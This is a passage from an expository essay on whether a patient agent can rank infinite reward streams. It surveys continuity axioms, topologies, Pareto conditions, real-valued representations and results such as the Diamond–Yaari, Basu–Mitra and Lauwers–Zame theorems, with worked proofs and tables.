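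The sup-norm theorem shows that some swap of rewards must matter to the agent, but not that the agent always prefers the earlier date. Suppose an agent adds up rewards using weights of 1/4 on period 1, 1/2 on period 2, and 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on for later periods. Its ranking is complete, strongly Paretian and continuous, but the agent prefers a unit in period 2 to a unit in period 1. The weights of any agent that adds up weighted rewards must still eventually shrink towards zero, as in Koopmans' theorem.

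The proof also requires that rewards can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. If all rewards are multiples of 0.01, any two different streams are at least 0.01 apart in the sup norm. Every ranking is then continuous in that norm, so requiring continuity rules out no rankings and the theorem does not apply. Later impossibility results, which drop continuity, do apply to such streams.

### Would a weaker Pareto axiom help?

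Strong Pareto requires the agent to value an improvement in a single period out of infinitely many. Replacing it with weak Pareto does not remove the conflict. According to Lauwers's survey, Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel proved in 2003 that no complete ranking combines weak Pareto with sup-norm continuity and finite anonymity.

A variation on the previous construction shows why. Let

y = (1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1/8, 2/8, ..., 7/8, ...)

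where the blocks have steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but never reach 0 or 1. Let y* be the stream we get by raising every reward by half the step of its block, so that it begins (3/4, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8, ...). It is higher than y in every period, so by weak Pareto it is better.

Rearrangements of y can again come as close to y* as we like. To raise period 1 from 1/2 to 3/4, for example, we can take the 3/4 from the block with steps of 1/8, move the 5/8 from that block into its place, and put the original 1/2 where the 5/8 was. No reward outside period 1 changes by more than 1/8, and using a finer block makes these changes smaller. We can raise the first million rewards in the same way, using a different late block for each. We can leave the later rewards alone, because y* raises them by only a tiny amount. So y* beats y, even though rearrangements that tie with y come as close to y* as we like,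 which is the same contradiction as before.

A patient agent whose preferences are sup-norm continuous must therefore ignore some improvements that affect every period. One such agent ranks streams by their infimum, the largest number that no reward falls below. This ranking is complete, continuous and anonymous, and it puts (2, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 1, 1, ...). But as Lauwers points out, it treats (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) and (0, 0, 0, ...) as equally good, although the first stream is higher in every period.

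### What each topology assumes about the far future

Economists have used several other topologies. *Ordering infinite utility streams* (Alcantud, 2012) compares five distances that Lauwers had studied. The table lists each distance and its value for a single unit in period n.

| Topology | Distance between two streams | Distance of e(n) from the zero stream |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The difference in each period t, multiplied by 1/2ᵗ, summed over all periods | 1/2ⁿ |
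| Mackey, for rewards within fixed bounds | The largest value of the difference in period t divided by t | 1/n |
| Campbell | 1/t, where t is the first period in which the streams differ at all | 1/n |
| Sup norm | The largest difference in any period | 1 |
| Svensson | The sum of the differences in all periods, but never more than 1 | 1 |

The first three distances give later periods less weight, so they discount the future regardless of the agent's preferences. The last two treat all periods alike.

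The product topology is the coarsest in the table, so the most streams count as close and continuity is hardest to satisfy. The Mackey topology is finer, the sup norm is finer again, and Svensson's topology is the finest of these four. Campbell's is finer than the product topology but does not fit into the rest of this order. A contradiction in a finer topology is more damaging because it uses a weaker continuity axiom, so the sup-norm theorem matters more than the short proof.

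A preference is myopic if a fixed improvement to the worse of two streams cannot reverse their ranking when the improvement begins late enough. In 1981, Donald Brown and Lucinda Lewis proved that every preference that is continuous in the Mackey topology is myopic. They also proved that the Mackey topology is the finest for which this is true, at least among the locally convex topologies that economists normally use.

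In *Future-blindness and the product topology*, Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026) call a preference eventually blind if the better of two streams stays strictly preferred when the worse one is improved only in sufficiently distant periods, even if the improvements are larger the later they come. They proved that the product topology is the finest locally convex topology for which every continuous preference is eventually blind.

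One of their examples shows that an agent can be myopic without being eventually blind. Suppose an agent values a stream at x1/2 + x2/4 + x3/8 + .... Adding 1 to every reward after period 10 is worth about 0.001 to this agent, and the same improvement after period 20 is worth about a millionth, so the agent is myopic. But if the improvement doubles with each period of delay, its value stays the same. Adding 1,024 to every reward after period 10 is worth exactly 1, and so is adding 1,048,576 to every reward after period 20. A large enough improvement can change the agent's preference between two streams no matter how distant it is, so the agent is not eventually blind.

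If the agent instead applied a bounded utility function to each reward, no compensation could grow fast enough, and the agent would be eventually blind. For the same reason, the product and Mackey topologies coincide on Diamond's streams, where no reward can exceed 1.

Economists had practical reasons for choosing these topologies. In the product topology, the set of plans that a consumer can afford is compact, which guarantees that a continuous preference has a best affordable plan. Peleg and Yaari used this topology in 1970 to prove that markets with infinitely many goods have an equilibrium. Truman Bewley used the Mackey topology for a similar purpose in 1972, and Aloisio Araujo showed in 1985 that an equilibrium of this kind requires myopia. These are good reasons to assume, in a theory of markets, that consumers neglect the distant future, but they don't show that a rational agent must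 neglect it.

Continuity in the sup norm assumes less about behaviour. A discounted sum is continuous in this norm, and with a factor of 0.95 it ranks fourteen periods at 1 followed by 0 for ever above fourteen periods at 0 followed by 1 for ever. Ranking by the infimum is also continuous, but it depends only on the worst period, wherever that falls. If we change the 0s to 0.1 and let one of the good periods in the first stream drop to 0, the infimum ranks the second stream higher. As Andrade and colleagues emphasise, sup-norm continuity permits patience but is not equivalent to it.

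### Which topologies permit equal treatment?

A complete ranking that is continuous in the product, Mackey or Campbell topology and treats all periods equally cannot have any strict preferences. Suppose such a ranking puts stream x above stream y. Replacing all rewards after some late date with 0 changes each stream very little in these topologies, so by continuity the shortened x still ranks above the shortened y.

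Each shortened stream has only finitely many non-zero rewards. Moving them all to later and later dates gives rearrangements that approach the zero stream, and by finite anonymity each rearrangement ties with the shortened stream. If the shortened stream were better or worse than the zero stream, then by continuity it would also be better or worse than rearrangements close enough to the zero stream. But it ties with all of them, so it must tie with the zero stream. This holds for both shortened streams, so they tie with each other, which is a contradiction.

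This argument needs no Pareto axiom. Alcantud credits Donald Campbell (1985) with the result for the Campbell topology. In *Equity, continuity, and myopia*, Shinotsuka (1997) proved a version for the Mackey topology. This version assumes only that strict preference is asymmetric, meaning that no two streams can each be better than the other.

Shinotsuka also obtained an impossibility result by defining myopia from the agent's preferences instead of assuming a topology. Patience and myopia conflict when strong Pareto also holds. By strong Pareto, the agent prefers e(1) to the zero stream. If it is myopic, it also prefers e(1) to a stream that gives nothing until some late date and then 1 in every period. But by strong Pareto, it prefers that stream to a single unit at the late date, and a patient agent is indifferent between that single unit and e(1).

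Lauwers (1997), in *Continuity and equity with infinite horizons*, concluded that the space of infinite streams has no natural topology and that what continuity requires is "manipulable". The product topology suits someone who wants optimal plans to exist, while the strict topology, which is the same as the Mackey topology, suits someone who wants every continuous linear rule to be a weighted sum with a finite total weight. Both conflict with equal treatment, and Lauwers argued that anyone who wants equal treatment should use the sup norm.

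The Diamond–Yaari theorem shows that a ranking that is continuous in the sup norm cannot both satisfy a Pareto axiom and treat all periods equally. In *Equity Among Generations*, Lars-Gunnar Svensson (1980) therefore looked for conditions under which a ranking can treat infinitely many generations equally. In his topology, a change is small only if its total over all periods is small. The losses in the late block in the proof with the stream x always add up to one unit, so every rearrangement of x is at distance 1 from x* by Svensson's measure, and the proof no longer works.

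Svensson proved that a complete ranking can satisfy finite anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity in his topology, but his proof does not give an explicit example. His continuity axiom is also very weak. In his topology, the streams (0, 0, 0, ...) and (0.001, 0.001, 0.001, ...) are as far apart as two streams can be, and they stay that far apart with a billionth in place of 0.001.

Mathematicians are still trying to avoid the conflict. *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (2024) uses quasi-pseudo-metrics, which are measures of distance that need not be the same in both directions and can be zero between two different streams. Such a measure could, for instance, count losses but not gains. Changing the measure changes what continuity means, so anyone who adopts a new one has to explain why it captures what made continuity attractive.

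### How little continuity does the conflict need?

Under sup-norm continuity, a strict preference still holds after small enough changes to either stream. The proof with x and x* uses only half of this condition, because it changes only the better stream. A symmetric proof, in which the first reward falls from 1 to 0, uses only the other half, because it changes only the worse stream. Either half is therefore enough for a contradiction.

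Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues (2006), in *On the Possibility of Continuous, Paretian and Egalitarian Evaluation of Infinite Utility*, assumed only upper semicontinuity, the half of continuity that concerns changes to the worse stream. They also weakened the other requirements, using weak Pareto and dropping completeness and transitivity. They replaced finite anonymity with a requirement that the agent favour evenness, or at least not dislike it.

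One of the axioms implies that replacing the first n rewards of a stream by their average never makes the stream worse. An agent that adds up rewards without discounting satisfies this, because averaging leaves the total unchanged. By weak Pareto, the stream (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) beats the zero stream. Its rewards add up to 2, so averaging the first 200 makes each of them slightly less than 0.01, and the rewards after that are smaller still. Averaging over more periods brings the stream as close to zero as we like in the sup norm. By semicontinuity, the original stream must therefore beat its averaged version when n is large enough, which contradicts the axiom.

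David Gale's cake problem has the same structure, since more and more even divisions of the cake approach the plan in which nobody eats anything. A continuous ranking cannot place each more even division above the one before it and still place that plan last.

Hara and colleagues also proved the conflict from a stronger version of the axiom, under which moving some reward from a better period to a worse one makes the stream strictly better, as long as the receiving period does not end up ahead. This proof does require strict preferences to have no cycles, because evening out a stream may take many separate transfers. Alcantud reports that later work by the same economists also dropped the Pareto axiom.

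They then asked whether a finer topology would avoid the problem. A topology is linear if adding streams and multiplying them by numbers are continuous operations. In any linear topology, (ε, ε, ε, ...) approaches the zero stream as ε shrinks. Hara and colleagues showed that for a complete ranking that satisfies weak Pareto, this convergence alone is enough to give upper semicontinuity in the sup norm. So no linear topology, however fine, avoids the problem, and the same is true for Diamond's theorem. Svensson's topology escapes this result only because it is not linear.

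This result lets us restate the continuity axiom without topology. The axiom requires that if x is better than y, we can subtract some fixed positive amount, perhaps very small, from every reward in x and the resulting stream will still be better than y.

The sup-norm proof needs only this principle and strong Pareto. Since x* ranks above x, the principle implies that x* reduced by some ε > 0 in every period still ranks above x. A rearrangement of x that is within ε of x* is at least as high in every period as this reduced stream, so it also ranks above x. This is a contradiction, because treating all periods equally requires the rearrangement to tie with x.

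### Robustness or a judgement about the far future?

Koopmans wanted continuity because a small change in a stream should not drastically change its place in the ranking. This matters in practice because no agent knows its future rewards exactly, and a ranking that the slightest forecast error can reverse is hard to use.

The sup norm, however, counts an error as small even if it occurs in every period, forever, in the same direction. A patient agent has every reason to care about such a permanent bias. The agent can still be robust to errors whose total is small. If the running total of one stream always stays at least one unit ahead of another's, errors that add up to less than half a unit in each stream cannot change which is ahead. Svensson's topology measures this kind of robustness.

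A defender of the sup norm can answer that the errors in forecasts of an endless future never add up to a small total. If an agent overestimates the rewards of one stream by 0.001 a period, the accumulated error exceeds a lead of one unit soon after period 1,000. A patient agent will therefore seldom be able to trust a comparison that depends on a finite lead, which is a serious difficulty in practice. But this is a limit on what the agent can know, since it can care which of two quantities is larger even when it cannot measure them precisely enough to tell.

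The continuity axiom also doesn't match robustness. If rewards come in hundredths of a unit, every ranking automatically satisfies sup-norm continuity, but the agent's forecasts are no more accurate. In the discrete topology, which counts no two different streams as close, every ranking is continuous whatever values the rewards take. Lauwers uses this second example to explain why economists consider continuity axioms on infinite streams controversial.

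Svensson held that continuity in this setting "also reflects a value judgement". That seems clearly right for the product, Mackey and Campbell topologies. They build in the judgement that events in the distant future eventually stop mattering, so it is unsurprising that a continuous ranking cannot treat all periods equally. An argument that patience is irrational comes close to assuming its conclusion if it rests on a theorem that uses one of these topologies.

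Using the sup norm assumes the conclusion less directly, since it permits some patient rankings. But the toll principle is also a value judgement. It implies that an agent who prefers one unit today to nothing must accept some toll in every future period to get it. An agent that counts every period equally will refuse, because the tolls eventually add up to more than the unit. A planner may still adopt the principle to protect individual generations. But when all the periods belong to a single agent, there is nobody else to protect, and it is hard to see what mistake the agent makes by adding up the tolls.

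Another attraction of continuity is that it can guarantee a real-valued representation, which economists value because it makes optimisation tractable. Diamond used a theorem of Debreu's to prove that a complete and strongly Paretian ranking has such a representation if it is continuous in the sup norm. But continuity is not necessary for one, so an agent that rejects the toll principle could still hope to give every stream a numerical score.

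## Can a patient ranking be expressed in real numbers if continuity is dropped?

A patient ranking that satisfies strong Pareto cannot be expressed in real numbers, even if continuity is dropped. In 2003, the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved, without assuming continuity, that no function that gives each stream a real number satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. This holds even if each period's reward can only be 0 or 1, a restriction that is enough to avoid the Diamond–Yaari theorem.

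The result also gives another way to prove Diamond's conclusion. A complete ranking that satisfies sup-norm continuity and strong Pareto could be represented in real numbers, which the theorem rules out for a patient agent.

### The proof

The proof compares the fractions between 0 and 1 with all the real numbers between 0 and 1. We can write all the fractions in one endless list that begins 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, but no list contains all the real numbers.

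Suppose a function W satisfies both axioms. We match period 1 with the first fraction on the list, period 2 with the second, and so on. For each real number z between 0 and 1, let x(z) be the stream with a 1 in every period whose fraction is less than z and a 0 in every other period.

Now let y(z) be x(z) with its first 0 raised to 1. By strong Pareto, W gives y(z) a higher value than x(z), so each z has an interval on the real line with these two values as its ends.

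These intervals never overlap. If w is larger than z, the stream x(w) has a 1 wherever x(z) does, and also in the infinitely many periods whose fractions lie between z and w. So y(z) can be higher than x(w) only in the period we raised.

If the fraction for that period is less than w, x(w) also has a 1 there. Then x(w) is never lower than y(z) and is higher in infinitely many periods, so it is better by strong Pareto.

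If the fraction is at least w, x(w) has a 0 in that period and y(z) has a 1. We swap this 1 with a 0 that y(z) has in a period whose fraction lies between z and w. The new stream ties with y(z) by finite anonymity. It is never higher than x(w), and x(w) is still higher in infinitely many periods, so x(w) is again better than y(z).

The table shows the swap for z = 0.3 and w = 0.45.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
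|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| x(0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y(0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y(0.3) with periods 1 and 2 swapped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In both cases, W assigns x(w) a higher value than y(z), so the interval for z lies below the interval for w. Every interval on the real line contains a fraction, and intervals that do not overlap contain different fractions. Each real number between 0 and 1 could therefore be matched with its own fraction. Since the fractions can be listed, these real numbers could be listed too. That is impossible, so W cannot exist.

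### Is an agent without a utility function incoherent?

Lexicographic preferences have no utility function for a similar reason, as Debreu showed in 1954. Suppose an agent compares pairs of real numbers (a, b) by their first number and uses the second only to break ties. For every a, it prefers (a, 1) to (a, 0), so a utility function would need an interval of values between the utilities of those two pairs. The intervals for different values of a could not overlap, because any pair with a larger first number is better. There would be one interval for each real number, which is again too many to fit on the real line without overlap.

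This agent can still compare every pair, and its preferences are never circular. It just has too many strict preferences for real numbers to represent. Svensson had already proved that complete rankings with both finite anonymity and strong Pareto exist, so Basu and Mitra's theorem likewise does not show that a patient agent is incoherent.

The number of streams does not explain the problem either. Suppose rewards can only be 0 or 1, and an impatient agent compares streams lexicographically, first by period 1, then by period 2, and so on. Reading each stream as a decimal, so that (1, 0, 1, 1, ...) becomes 0.1011..., gives this agent a utility function, because it always prefers the stream with the larger decimal. A patient agent whose preferences satisfy strong Pareto has no utility function on the same streams.

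Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, point out that without a real-valued function a planner cannot use the standard techniques of constrained maximisation to find the best policy, although comparing options in pairs could still guide decisions. The agent also cannot maximise expected utility in the usual sense, because that requires a real-valued utility for every stream it could receive with certainty. It would need another way to compare gambles, perhaps with utilities outside the real numbers.

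### Weak Pareto and the set of possible rewards

If an agent accepts only weak Pareto, the answer depends on Y, the set of rewards possible in a single period. In 2007, Basu and Mitra showed that when Y is {1, 2, 3, ...}, the agent can score each stream by its lowest reward. This score ignores the order of the periods and satisfies weak Pareto. If stream x has a higher reward than stream y in every period, then y's reward is lower still in the period where x reaches its lowest reward, so y has the lower score.

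The argument fails when a stream can fall forever without reaching a lowest reward, as (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) does. Basu and Mitra also proved that when Y contains all the numbers from 0 to 1, no function satisfies both weak Pareto and finite anonymity.

Ram Sewak Dubey and Mitra showed in 2011 that a function with both properties exists if and only if Y contains no subset ordered like the integers (..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ...). The numbers ..., 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... are ordered this way, and they all lie between 0 and 1.

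The order of the rewards matters, not just their number. Suppose Y consists of 0, 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, ..., which rise towards 1/2, and 1, 5/6, 3/4, 7/10, ..., which fall towards 1/2. Y has as many members as the integers, but it satisfies the condition because no subset of it is ordered like the integers. Such a subset would need an endlessly falling sequence below an endlessly rising one, but in Y the endlessly falling sequences all lie above the endlessly rising ones.

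We can adapt the 2003 proof to show why integer rewards are a problem. For each z, we assign, in order, the rewards 1, 2, 3, ... to the periods whose fractions are less than z, and −1, −2, −3, ... to the others. By weak Pareto, adding 1 to every reward makes the stream better, so each z again has an interval.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
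| Stream for 0.3 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −4 | 2 | −5 |
| The same stream plus 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 | −3 | 3 | −4 |
| Stream for 0.45 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |

Infinitely many fractions lie between 0.3 and 0.45, and their periods have positive rewards in the stream for 0.45 instead of the negative ones in the stream for 0.3. Each such period also pushes every later positive reward up by 1 and every later negative reward up towards −1. After period 7, the stream for 0.45 is therefore always higher than the raised stream for 0.3.

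Rearranging the first seven periods is enough to show that the stream for 0.45 is better than the raised stream. In descending order, the raised stream's rewards are 3, 2, 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4, while those of the stream for 0.45 are 4, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3, which are higher at every place. The two intervals therefore do not overlap. The same argument works for any two numbers z and w if we rearrange enough early periods. It depends only on the order of the rewards, so it applies to any subset ordered like the integers.

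### A rule that counts low rewards

Scoring a stream by its lowest reward satisfies weak Pareto, but it ignores any improvement that leaves the lowest reward unchanged. For example, it gives (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) the same score. For the sets that meet their condition, Dubey and Mitra used a weighted average of a stream's infimum and its supremum, which is the smallest number that no reward exceeds. This average also misses some improvements, since it gives (1, 3, 2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 3, 1, 1, 1, ...) the same score.

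An agent might therefore want to satisfy almost weak Pareto, which says that a stream is better if it is lower in no period and higher in all but finitely many. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, October 2026) proves that this stronger axiom needs no further restriction on rewards. A patient real-valued function that satisfies it exists exactly when Y contains no subset ordered like the integers.

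When Y is {1, 2, 3, ...}, their rule has the agent count how many periods of a stream have a reward of 1, then how many have a reward of 2, and so on. If a reward occurs infinitely often, the agent stops counting and writes ∞ for that reward and all higher ones. The resulting list of counts is the stream's profile. The agent compares two profiles at the first place where they differ and prefers the stream with the smaller number there.

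| Stream, from best to worst | Profile |
|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3, 3, ...) | 0, 0, ∞, ∞, ... |
| (2, 9, 9, 9, ...) | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, ∞, ... |
| (2, 2, 2, 2, ...) | 0, ∞, ∞, ∞, ... |
| (1, 9, 9, 9, ...) | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, ∞, ... |
| (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) | 1, ∞, ∞, ∞, ... |
| (1, 2, 1, 2, ...) and (1, 9, 1, 9, ...) | ∞, ∞, ∞, ∞, ... |

The rule satisfies almost weak Pareto because every set of positive whole numbers has a smallest member. Suppose x is never lower than y and is higher in every period after some date. Let r be the lowest reward in x after that date. Then x has only finitely many rewards below r, all on or before that date. In each of those periods y is also below r, and y is below r in at least one later period, where x equals r. So y has more rewards below r than x, and the first difference between their profiles favours x.

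The rule is also patient in a very strong sense, because rearranging a stream leaves the counts unchanged, even if infinitely many rewards move.

The rule is stationary too. Deleting a shared first reward of 5, for example, lowers each stream's count of 5s by one if that count is finite and leaves it unchanged if it is infinite, so the order of the streams stays the same. The weighted average of infimum and supremum is not stationary. It gives (1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ...) and (1/2, 3/4, 4/5, ...) the same score, but deleting the shared 1/2 gives the second stream a higher infimum and so a higher score.

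### From profiles to real numbers

Although this comparison goes through a list from the start, like the lexicographic preferences that have no utility function, it can have one because a countable set of profiles is enough to separate all the others.

A single list can contain every profile that consists of finitely many finite counts followed by ∞ forever. Whenever one profile is better than another, some profile on the list is strictly better than the worse one and no better than the better one. To find it, we copy the better profile up to and including the first entry where the two differ, then write ∞ for every later entry.

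The agent then scores each stream by going through the list. Starting from 0, it adds 1/2 if the stream's profile is at least as good as the first profile on the list, 1/4 if it is at least as good as the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. A better profile passes every test that a worse one passes and at least one more, so it gets a higher score. All the scores lie between 0 and 1. In Basu and Mitra's proof, by contrast, there is a separate gap for every real number, and no list can contain a profile for each gap.

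### What the counting rule ignores

An agent that follows this rule ignores everything above the lowest reward that occurs infinitely often. It is indifferent between (3, 3, 3, ...) and (9, 3, 3, 3, ...), which violates strong Pareto. It is also indifferent between a stream that gives 3 in every period and one that gives 9 in 999 of every 1,000 periods and 3 in the other. It is indifferent among all streams in which 1 occurs infinitely often.

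When no low reward recurs forever, the agent can be very sensitive to the reward in a single period. It prefers (2, 2, 2, ...) to (1, 9, 9, 9, ...), and would even if each 9 were a million. So it sometimes refuses to give up one unit in one period for any lasting gain, and at other times sees no value in raising the reward from 2 to 9 in half of all periods.

This also explains how the rule can be stationary without leading to Koopmans' discounted sum. The rule violates independence, because the agent prefers a first reward of 2 to a first reward of 1 if 3s follow, but is indifferent between them if 1s follow.

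Which rewards the agent counts first depends on the set of possible rewards, Y. If Y is {−1, −2, −3, ...}, there is a highest reward but no lowest one, so Dubey and Laguzzi reverse the rule. The agent counts the −1s first and prefers more of them. It ranks (−1, −1, −1000, −1000, ...) above (−1, −2, −2, −2, ...) because the first stream has two −1s and the second has only one. For sets like the one that approaches 1/2 from both sides, the agent alternates between counting high rewards and counting low ones.

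An agent has no obvious reason to care most about its worst periods when rewards are positive and about its best periods when rewards are negative, so the rule is better understood as a proof that the axioms are compatible than as advice about what to prefer.

### Improvements in some periods but not all

Several axioms lie between strong Pareto and almost weak Pareto, and they differ in how many periods must improve before a stream counts as better. In *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009) found that Basu and Mitra's impossibility remains when an agent may ignore improvements in finitely many periods but must value improvements in infinitely many.

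An agent could instead consider the share of periods that improve. If every second period improves, the share in the first n periods approaches 1/2 as n grows. In other cases, the share keeps rising and falling without converging. The highest value that the share keeps coming arbitrarily close to is the upper density of the improved periods, and the lowest such value is the lower density. When the two are equal, their common value is called the density.

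Upper asymptotic Pareto requires the agent to prefer one stream to another if it is never lower and is higher in a set of periods with positive upper density. Dubey and colleagues proved in 2020 that no patient real-valued function satisfies this axiom, even with only two rewards. They replaced each period in the 2003 proof with a block of periods, where block n runs from just after period (n − 1)! to period n!. Block 10 contains 90 per cent of the first 10! periods, and block 100 contains 99 per cent of the first 100!. If every period in infinitely many blocks improves, the improved periods have upper density 1, even if their share of all periods so far falls close to zero between those blocks.

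Giving each z an interval requires improving infinitely many blocks while preserving the comparison with every larger number w. The chosen blocks have fractions that fall towards z. All but finitely many of these fractions are less than w, so the stream for w already has 1s in those blocks. Finitely many swaps deal with the remaining blocks.

Lower asymptotic Pareto requires the agent to value an improvement only if the set of improved periods has positive lower density. Petri proved in 2019 that a patient function can satisfy this axiom when Y is finite, but not when Y is infinite. One function that works for a finite Y is the long-run average reward or, if the running average doesn't converge, the lowest value to which it keeps returning. With finitely many possible rewards, there is a smallest possible gain, so the average must rise if the share of periods with gains stays above some positive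 number at all late dates. With infinitely many rewards, the gains can shrink towards zero, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... do, and then the average need not change.

Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021), in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, showed that a patient function still exists only if Y is finite, even when a preference is required only if the improved periods have density one. The improved periods have density one if, for example, every period improves except 1, 4, 9, 16 and the other square numbers. The counting rule fails this weaker requirement because a reward of 1 in every square-numbered period is enough to put a stream in last place.

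| The agent prefers a stream that is never lower and is higher in ... | Sets Y for which a patient real-valued function exists | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| at least one period | None with two or more rewards | Basu and Mitra, 2003 |
| infinitely many periods | None with two or more rewards | Crespo and colleagues |
| periods with positive upper density | None with two or more rewards | Dubey and colleagues (2020) |
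| periods with positive lower density | Finite sets | Petri, 2019 |
| periods with density one | Finite sets | Petri, 2019, and Dubey and colleagues (2021) |
| all but finitely many periods | Sets with no subset ordered like the integers | Dubey and Laguzzi |
| every period | Sets with no subset ordered like the integers | Dubey and Mitra, 2011 |

A patient ranking can be expressed in real numbers, even when rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, if the agent only has to prefer one stream to another when it is higher by at least some fixed amount in every period. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, mention one function that works, the limit inferior, which is the lowest level to which a stream's rewards keep returning.

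An agent that measures its rewards to a fixed number of decimal places within fixed bounds has a finite Y. It can then use the long-run average, which is much more sensible than the counting rule. The average assigns 5 to (1, 9, 1, 9, ...) and 1.5 to (1, 2, 1, 2, ...). But the agent is indifferent to the rewards in any finite number of periods, so it would accept a million years at the lowest reward for no benefit. Strong Pareto would rule out this indifference, but no patient real-valued function satisfies strong Pareto.

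Giving up a real-valued utility seems to compromise rationality less than this indifference does, provided the agent still has a ranking it can use. Finding one may be difficult, because Dubey (2011) proved in *Fleurbaey–Michel conjecture on equitable weak Paretian social welfare order* that when Y contains a subset ordered like the integers, no explicitly describable complete ranking satisfies both finite anonymity and weak Pareto.

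## Do complete patient rankings exist, and can anyone write one down?

Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying finite anonymity and strong Pareto exist. But his proof does not specify how the ranking orders most pairs of streams, and later theorems show that no one can explicitly describe such a ranking.

### Svensson's proof

The first step is to sort streams into groups. Two streams belong to the same group if rearranging finitely many rewards turns one into the other. A patient agent is indifferent between all the streams in a group, so it only has to rank the groups.

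Next, we place one group above a different group if some stream in the first is never lower than some stream in the second. For example, the group of (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...) is above the group of (1, 0, 0, ...), because swapping the first two rewards of the former gives (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...), which is never lower than (1, 0, 0, ...). Two groups cannot each be above the other. If they were, some stream would be higher than a finite rearrangement of itself in at least one period and lower in none. This is impossible because a finite rearrangement doesn't change the sum of the rewards it moves.

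Economists call this order the Suppes–Sen grading principle. It leaves many pairs unranked, including the streams a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and b = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) from earlier. Any finite rearrangement of a still has a 0 in every late even period, where b has a 1, so it can't be at least as good as b in every period. The same argument, applied to the odd periods, shows that no finite rearrangement of b is at least as good as a in every period.

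The last step uses Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 lemma that every partial order can be extended to a complete one without reversing any comparison. If two groups a and b are unranked relative to each other, we can put a above b. By transitivity, every group at or above a must then go above every group at or below b. This can't create a cycle, because a cycle would mean that b was already above a. We can then rank another unranked pair, and so on.

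There are too many pairs to settle one after another, so the lemma relies on the axiom of choice. Under this axiom, for any family of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each set, even when no rule determines which. The axiom implies that there is an extension to which we can add no further decisions. That extension must be complete, since otherwise we could decide one more pair.

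We could just as well have started by putting b above a. The proof shows that complete rankings of both kinds exist, but it gives no reason to choose between them.

### Letting an ultrafilter choose the horizons

We can also obtain a complete ranking by comparing running totals. For two streams x and y, we collect all the dates at which x's total so far is at least as high as y's. The agent judges x at least as good as y if this set of dates counts as large.

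If only sets that leave out finitely many dates count as large, the agent cannot compare two streams whose lead keeps changing hands. To compare every pair, it needs a consistent verdict on every set of dates. An ultrafilter provides one. It is a collection of "large" sets that meets four conditions:

- The empty set is not large.
- The overlap of two large sets is large.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
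- For every set, either the set or its complement is large.

An ultrafilter is free if no finite set is large. Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, shows that a free ultrafilter turns running totals into a complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto. The second and third ultrafilter conditions make the ranking transitive, and the fourth makes it complete. Finite anonymity holds because a finite rearrangement changes only finitely many running totals. Strong Pareto holds because raising one reward raises every running total from that point on.

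The existence of free ultrafilters also depends on a form of the axiom of choice, and nobody can specify one. The rankings they produce violate stationarity. Stream a is ahead of b at odd dates and level with it at even ones. If the set of odd dates is large, the agent prefers a, but placing a 0 in front of both streams moves the lead to the even dates and makes the agent indifferent. If the set of even dates is large, the agent is indifferent at first and prefers a after the 0 is added.

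Lauwers also notes the odd result that the agent prefers (1, 0, 0, ...) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...). Both streams add up to 1, but the second stream's running total always stays below 1. He regards this preference as a type of impatience. One can avoid it by first checking whether the differences between the two streams have a finite sum.

### Why no explicit ranking is possible

In 2003, Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured that nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and weak Pareto. Luc Lauwers and William Zame each proved a version of it using different methods, and the result is now called the Lauwers–Zame theorem.

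Lauwers's version allows only the rewards 0 and 1. Weak Pareto then ranks only one pair of streams, (1, 1, 1, ...) above (0, 0, 0, ...), because no other stream is higher than another in every period. He therefore uses intermediate Pareto, under which a stream is at least as good as another if it is never lower, and strictly better if it is also higher in infinitely many periods. He proves that a ranking with this property and finite anonymity is either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly. The result still holds if more rewards are allowed, because a complete ranking of the larger set of streams also ranks the streams of 0s and 1s.

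The proof uses an idea from a theorem in logic that Frank Ramsey proved in 1928, the year of his paper on saving. If we colour every pair of whole numbers red or blue, some infinite set of numbers has pairs of only one colour. The same is true for triples and for sets of any other fixed finite size, but it can fail if we colour infinite sets. A colouring of the infinite sets of whole numbers is non-Ramsey if every such set has infinite subsets of both colours.

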